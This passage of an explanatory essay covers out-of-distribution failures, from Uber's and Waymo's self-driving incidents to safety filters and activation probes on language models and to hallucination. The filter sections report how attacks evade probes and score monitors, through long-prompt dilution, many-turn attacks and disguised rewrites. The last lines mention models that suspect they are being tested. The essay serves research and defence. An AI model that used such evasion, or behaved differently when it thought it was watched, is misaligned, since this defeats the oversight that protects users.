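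Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and gave objects labeled "other" no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it could not calculate the object's speed and treated the object as stationary.

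| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
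| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. "Pedestrian" is missing from the table because Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did have a label for objects it could not identify, like the extra class that developers can add to a cat-and-dog classifier. That label did not help, because the software predicted that such objects would stay where they were.

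The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency maneuvers, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, and she was looking at her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had started braking at 1.2 seconds, at 7 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph.

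The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The software can then predict the object's path correctly even if the label is wrong, so this fix is more robust than adding a label for each kind of person who might cross a road.

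### How often the next event will be new

Developers can prepare for any kind of event they have thought of or seen. While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often other kinds of events will occur, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose that a company has logged n = 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, such as "mattress on the road" or "officer directing traffic at a broken signal". Let N₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once, here 300. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log is

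N₁ / n = 300 / 10,000 = 3%.

To see why, take any event in the log and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been new at that point only if no other event in the log was of the same kind. This is true of 300 of the 10,000 events. If the events are exchangeable, any of them could equally well have come last, so about 3% of last arrivals are new, and the next event should be much the same. More exactly, if kind k has probability pₖ and events are independent, then

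E[N₁] / n = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹,

and the right side is the probability that the n-th event is of a kind that the first n − 1 did not include. The company doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common any of them is.

A fleet that has 1,000 unusual events a week should therefore expect about 30 of them to be of unfamiliar kinds. The estimate can't be used to identify which ones, because it uses only the counts in the log and so gives every new event the same 3% chance of being unfamiliar. A detector would have to find them from sensor data, which is difficult for the same reasons as with foreign photographs.

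The 3% also depends on how finely the company divides events into kinds. If "closed freeway lane" is one kind, the November incidents were familiar, since Waymo had listed 13 of that kind in the spring. If a ramp with a closure sign, a gap between cones and a line of police cars are three kinds, the line of police cars may have been new. Nobody can tell from the data alone which division is right, just as nobody could tell from Paul's file which reference class was right for him. The useful division groups events for which the same response is safe.

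Two other conditions are hard to meet on the road. Events must be exchangeable, which they are not if the company moves into a snowy city or onto freeways, where a log from the streets of Phoenix is little help in predicting what is left to discover. The log must also contain the events, but a car that drives between cones without reacting to them may record an ordinary trip. The company then learns of it only if a passenger or worker notices or a later review finds it.

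### Limits on where the cars may drive

When a car handles an event badly, the most reliable response is to keep the car away from places where that event happens. Engineers call the permitted roads and conditions the car's *operational design domain*. A car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whether or not its software can recognize a cone. Like the incubator manufacturer's known gap, this guarantee comes from something people know about the world and does not have to be learned from the sample.

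Such a limit has to use facts available before the car meets the problem, like the type of road, the map or the weather forecast. Waymo's interim remedy for flooding tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to an acknowledgment letter from NHTSA (2026). In June it also improved its information about planned construction. Road authorities announce planned work in advance, but no map could have shown the police officers who were slowing traffic.

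Limits on service also have drawbacks. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pickup and drop-off times. This would prevent most school-bus incidents there, but parents would lose the service when they might want it. Without freeways, trips take longer and use streets with more pedestrians and intersections. Whether avoiding freeways makes a trip safer depends on crash rates on both kinds of road, and the 11 closed-lane incidents, none of which involved a collision, are not enough to compare those rates.

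### Asking a person or stopping

Waymo's cars can also send a question to a remote assistant, who sees the camera images and answers while the software keeps driving. People are good at interpreting odd scenes, and Waymo's June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter freeway construction zones. But the car must detect that it needs help, or someone must be watching it. Even a quick answer might take five seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels almost 150 meters in that time.

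Many cars can request help at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused delays and added to congestion. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends a request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, so about four assistants are busy at any time. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 100 assistants.

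A car can abstain by slowing down or stopping while it waits. The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule is usually low on a quiet street, but it may be high on a freeway, where a stopped car can cause a crash.

A fallback can also depend on the judgment that has just failed. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its programmed response and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Waymo's school-bus and hand-signal recalls involved a milder version of this problem. The cars stopped correctly, but their software had to interpret the same scene that had made them stop to determine when to go again.

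### Patching after incidents

Waymo's main long-term response is to study incidents and change the software. This is a considerable advantage over human drivers, because one car's mistake can lead to a correction in every car. In June the company updated 3,871 vehicles in two weeks. But because the cars run the same software, they can share a mistake just as easily. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next may misread it too, whereas a second human driver may well read it correctly. The filings list five events on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area.

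In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticizes the company for fixing problems too quickly and investigating them too late. By his count, the construction zones were the third problem, after flooded roads and school buses, in which a quick fix led to further incidents and eventually a recall. He argues that a company that put safety first would have investigated thoroughly after the first event on April 11. The November incidents, which happened after he wrote, support his argument.

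There were 13 listed events between April 11 and May 18, before the June update, and 11 between October 1 and November 9, a period of similar length. These counts don't show that the update was useless, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the fall. Without the mileage for both periods, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate per mile fell.

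It also takes time to learn whether a patch works. Between October 1 and November 6 there were eight incidents in 37 days. If incidents were independent and an update changed nothing, the chance of two weeks without one would be

exp(−14 × 8/37) ≈ 5%.

So the company would need about two weeks of normal freeway driving without this mistake before it had reasonable evidence of any improvement. It would actually need longer, because several cars often make the same mistake on the same day.

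Even perfect patches leave some events uncovered. Suppose 120 kinds of event appear exactly twice in the log of 10,000 events. Good's method estimates that the 300 kinds seen once will together make up 2 × 120/10,000 = 2.4% of future events. If engineers prepared the cars for all 300, they would deal with that 2.4%, but about 3% of events would still be of kinds that nobody had logged. General measures, such as Uber's decision to keep an object's earlier positions, can help with some of these too.

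The strongest argument for letting the cars drive while Waymo improves them is their crash record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would be expected to have 26. Waymo employees worked on both studies, but crash reports and insurance claims are harder to interpret selectively than a company's own log of near misses. Rivers notes that by September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

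These differences are large, so the cars probably prevent many injuries on the roads where they have driven most. But Kusano and colleagues compared crashes only on surface streets, not freeways. A crash rate also averages collisions over all driving, so the 11 incidents, none of which ended in a collision, don't raise it, however dangerous they were for the people working behind the cones. Even if each such incident had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incidents.

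## Safety filters on language models

Companies that run chatbots have a problem similar to Waymo's, because nobody can list every kind of user request in advance. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but this training does not always work. Many companies therefore add a *safety filter*, a small classifier that labels each request harmful or harmless. Some filters take the text as input. Others, called *activation probes*, use the language model's learned representation of the request, which is the set of numbers the model computes while processing the text. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes these numbers.

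### Foreign to the model and foreign to the filter

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) point out in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that training language models on much of the web has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a user asks in Welsh how to remove limescale from a kettle. The training text probably contains Welsh, kettles and limescale, but perhaps never all three together, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whether that makes the request unfamiliar.

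A safety filter's training sample might be a few thousand prompts from sources that its developers can name, so it is easy to tell what kinds of input the sample lacks. If the prompts are all short questions in English, then a question in Welsh or a 300-page document is unlike anything in the sample, even if the language model handles both well. Broad pretraining can put useful information into the filter's representations, as it did for image networks, but the filter still has to learn from its own small sample which parts of that information indicate harm.

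A company can also make "foreign" easier to define by giving the model a narrow job. Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector that learns only from requests within an assistant's intended scope. It records which features of the representation tend to follow one another from layer to layer of the network. In one analysis, its AUROC averaged 0.92 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.84 when they looked at each layer separately. With a small model, the detector did much worse on a dataset of requests with 150 narrow purposes, probably because many of them activated the same features.

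### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026 Google DeepMind described its attempt to build probes that recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, worked with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each probe in four steps:

1. Collect attack prompts and harmless ones, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks.
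2. Run every prompt through Gemini and save the activations of one middle layer. This gives a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. Fit a small network that turns these lists into one score, which should be high for attacks and low for other prompts.
4. Choose a threshold on separate prompts. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare.

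A common design, the attention probe, computes for each token j a score vⱼ and a weight aⱼ. The score of the prompt is in essence the weighted average

Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ.

Giving more weight to the tokens of a harmful request works for short prompts, but in long prompts the other tokens can outweigh them. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens with a weight of 1,000 each, and every other token has a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 95% of the total weight. If someone pastes it into 900,000 tokens of code, it gets 2%.

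Adding long prompts to the training sample made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues changed the probe's design instead. The new probe takes the weighted average within each window of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so harmless text elsewhere can no longer hide an attack. The table compares the old and new designs, both trained without long prompts, with an attention probe trained with long prompts and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter.

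| Test | Attention probe | New probe | Attention probe, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Many-turn attacks missed | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless many-turn security talks flagged | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 19.7% |

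The new design nearly solved the problem of long prompts. Taking a maximum can make false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more windows that could set one off. If one harmless window in a million looks like an attack, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 tokens. Two other designs that used maximums flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long prompts.

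Conversations whose harmful purpose emerges over several turns remained difficult to detect, although the training sample included some. The new probe missed fewer of them than the attention probe but flagged more harmless conversations about security, so part of the improvement may come from accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Judging from the percentages, there appear to have been only 61 of these harmless conversations. The attention probe flagged 2 of them and the new probe flagged 7.

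Like the fruit detector, the new probe would raise mostly false alarms. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the probe catches 91% of attacks, only about 1.3% of the prompts it flags would be attacks. The researchers therefore tested a form of abstention, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini services.

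### Filters that learned the wording

Tests on familiar data can miss a classifier's weaknesses. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets, but caught at most 43% of harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% on the original datasets to 0.4% on a new one.

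To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. After another rewrite changed the sentence structure but kept the harmless meaning, the probes classified at least 83% of the prompts correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. They had evidently learned typical phrasings and words more than harmfulness. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets.

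A more varied training sample helps. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. That is much better than Wang's results might suggest, but a probe with a high AUROC can still have the wrong threshold for a new dataset.

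The drop may have a similar cause to the one in the X-ray study. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right for 89% of prompts using the raw activations and 96.6% using features extracted from them. But recognizing the source cannot fully explain the drop, because the probe's performance also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Standard remedies, such as giving some training prompts more weight, did not eliminate the drop.

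A partial remedy that takes little extra compute is to add an instruction after the user's text asking the model to classify it, and have the probe read the model's activations there. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this with three models on datasets the probe was not trained on. The best average gain was about 4 points of AUROC. Asking the model to sort the text into "malicious" and "benign" worked no better for ranking than using "A" and "B" without saying what the letters meant. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak, including two datasets on which AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.90.

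### Thirty-eight probes and a word count

The most thorough comparison, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026), tested 38 ways of reading activations on 15 language models. One of these was Latent Guard, a published filter that compares the model's representation at the end of a request with the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Its inventors hoped it would catch harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

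All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompt. The researchers then tested them on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests in slang or with a respectable-sounding justification, and others were harmless requests with violent words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The original Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62 on these prompts. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.75 and did better than Latent Guard on all 15 models.

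That comparison is a little unfair, since the original Latent Guard was trained on 200 prompts and the word-count classifier on 4,000. The table therefore shows filters trained on the same 4,000 prompts, and Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. The last column gives results with each filter's threshold set so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the language model refused, typically 4.5%. The language models themselves refused 32% of the harmful prompts.

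| Filter | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small network reading a general-purpose summary of the text | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

The language model's activations contained more information than word counts, but a linear probe on them ranked prompts no better than a network that did not use them. Training also shifted the probe's errors from some prompts to others. When its training sample included enough harmless but alarming prompts, the probe learned to let them pass. But at a threshold suited to those prompts, it flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of attempts to get around a model's safety training. The language models refused only about 4% of these requests.

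Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts when it read the activations just before the model's reply, more than when it read them at the end of the request. To test what it was detecting just before the reply, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. The filter's score tended to follow each model's decision, whereas a measure of harmfulness should have scored the same prompt similarly in both models. Such a filter can catch hesitant or partial answers that a search for refusal phrases misses, but it is a poor check on a model that readily answers harmful prompts.

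### A test with shorter texts in more languages

Filters that read text can fail in the same way. PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, asked entrants in 2026 to judge whether a language model's step-by-step reasoning about a query was safe. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) reports that one of the models he tried had a macro F1 score of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test. Macro F1 averages the results for the safe and unsafe classes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 if the classes are equally common.

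The training texts had 40 to 56 steps on average and were all in one language. The test texts had about 5 steps and covered more than 15 languages. Condrey could have used a program that counted steps to detect that the test texts differed from the training texts, but not to find which answers were wrong. A word-based classifier scored lower in validation (0.793) but higher on the test (0.500), so validation had favored the wrong model.

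Condrey's final entry scored 0.66 and came third of seven in a task where even the winner scored only 0.75. It mainly checked whether a large language model judged the query harmful and whether the text contained one of many refusal phrases in 22 languages. These checks depend less on the length or language of the reasoning, but they can miss reasoning that goes along with a harmful query if the model has judged the query harmless.

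### Watching the scores over time

A company that cannot check every label can at least watch whether its filter's scores change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the last 100 or 200 scores with the same number from an earlier reference period. It computes

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

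where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, and raises an alarm if D is too large. Like the test on a thousand X-rays, it judges many cases together.

Leong ran 800 tests with four filters. In each, 500 harmless prompts preceded 300 from another source, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. The remaining tests failed because of false alarms, not missed changes.

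As with the X-rays, an alarm does not show that accuracy has fallen. Even a filter that classified every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm in these tests, because harmful prompts had replaced harmless ones. When Leong mixed ordinary conversation, creative writing and computer code into the harmless traffic, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after he recalibrated the threshold on this mixture.

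The monitor is also insensitive to small changes. If a share m of the traffic is foreign, then

F_new − F_reference = m (F_foreign − F_reference),

so the true distribution moves by at most m. Two samples of 100 scores from the same source already differ by more than 0.19 in about 5% of comparisons. In a simulation, the monitor needed 20% foreign prompts to detect a change in at least 80% of streams. A method that adds up small deviations over time could manage with 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Two runs gave contradictory results for its false alarms on mixed traffic, so its practical value is uncertain.

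A monitor of a filter's scores is weakest when someone deliberately evades the filter, because a successful evasion gives a harmful prompt the same low score as a harmless one and the distribution of scores hardly changes. In one of Leong's experiments with such prompts, the monitor failed in 38 of 40 runs. A second filter can help, because a prompt altered to fool one filter may not fool another. Comparing the scores of two filters exposed 37 of 49 prompts that had passed the first. But an attack on two closely related filters at once got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

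Deliberate evasion also undermines the statistical guarantees described earlier, because attackers choose cases that the filter handles badly. Those guarantees hold only if new cases resemble old ones or differ from them in a known way. Google DeepMind's new probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to disguise them, compared with 8.6% of plain short attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their changes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

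### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

A language model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary question. If a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist, the wording is familiar, but the question differs from similar ones in a way that matters because the model may never have learned the date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models invent answers for two reasons. The first is statistical. A model will produce some plausible false statements if nothing in its training text allows it to distinguish them from true ones. They connect this with the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

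The second reason is that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected score is 64 if it guesses and 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest. Developers who want high scores will therefore favor models that guess. If a wrong answer loses k points, Chow's rule applies, and the model should answer only if its chance p of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With k = 1, guessing lowers the expected score in the example from 60 to 28.

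Kalai and colleagues want the main existing tests to adopt such penalties, because adding separate tests for invented answers would leave the incentive to guess in place. Their argument explains why models guess, but a penalty produces good abstentions only if the model can estimate p. There is some evidence that models can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that earlier research found larger models' confidence to be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

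Made-up terms are a simple test, because the right response is always to say that the term is unknown. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models, several of them older open ones. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a made-up term meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So they could apparently often recognize a made-up term but defined it anyway when the question assumed it existed. Overall error rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that declined to answer more often on made-up terms also tended to decline more often on real ones, so a low error rate partly reflects general caution.

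Some tests already penalize guessing. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

Models have improved much since then. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly on the current version of the test. Even if all its other answers were wrong, its score would be 79 − 21 = 58. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so it declines in nearly all such cases. This is strong evidence that a model can learn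 to decline questions. But LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Judging how well a model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't also requires checking how many it declines that it could have answered.

Some recent models write in their reasoning that a task may be a test. If they behave differently when a task looks like a test, test cases may not be representative of real use.
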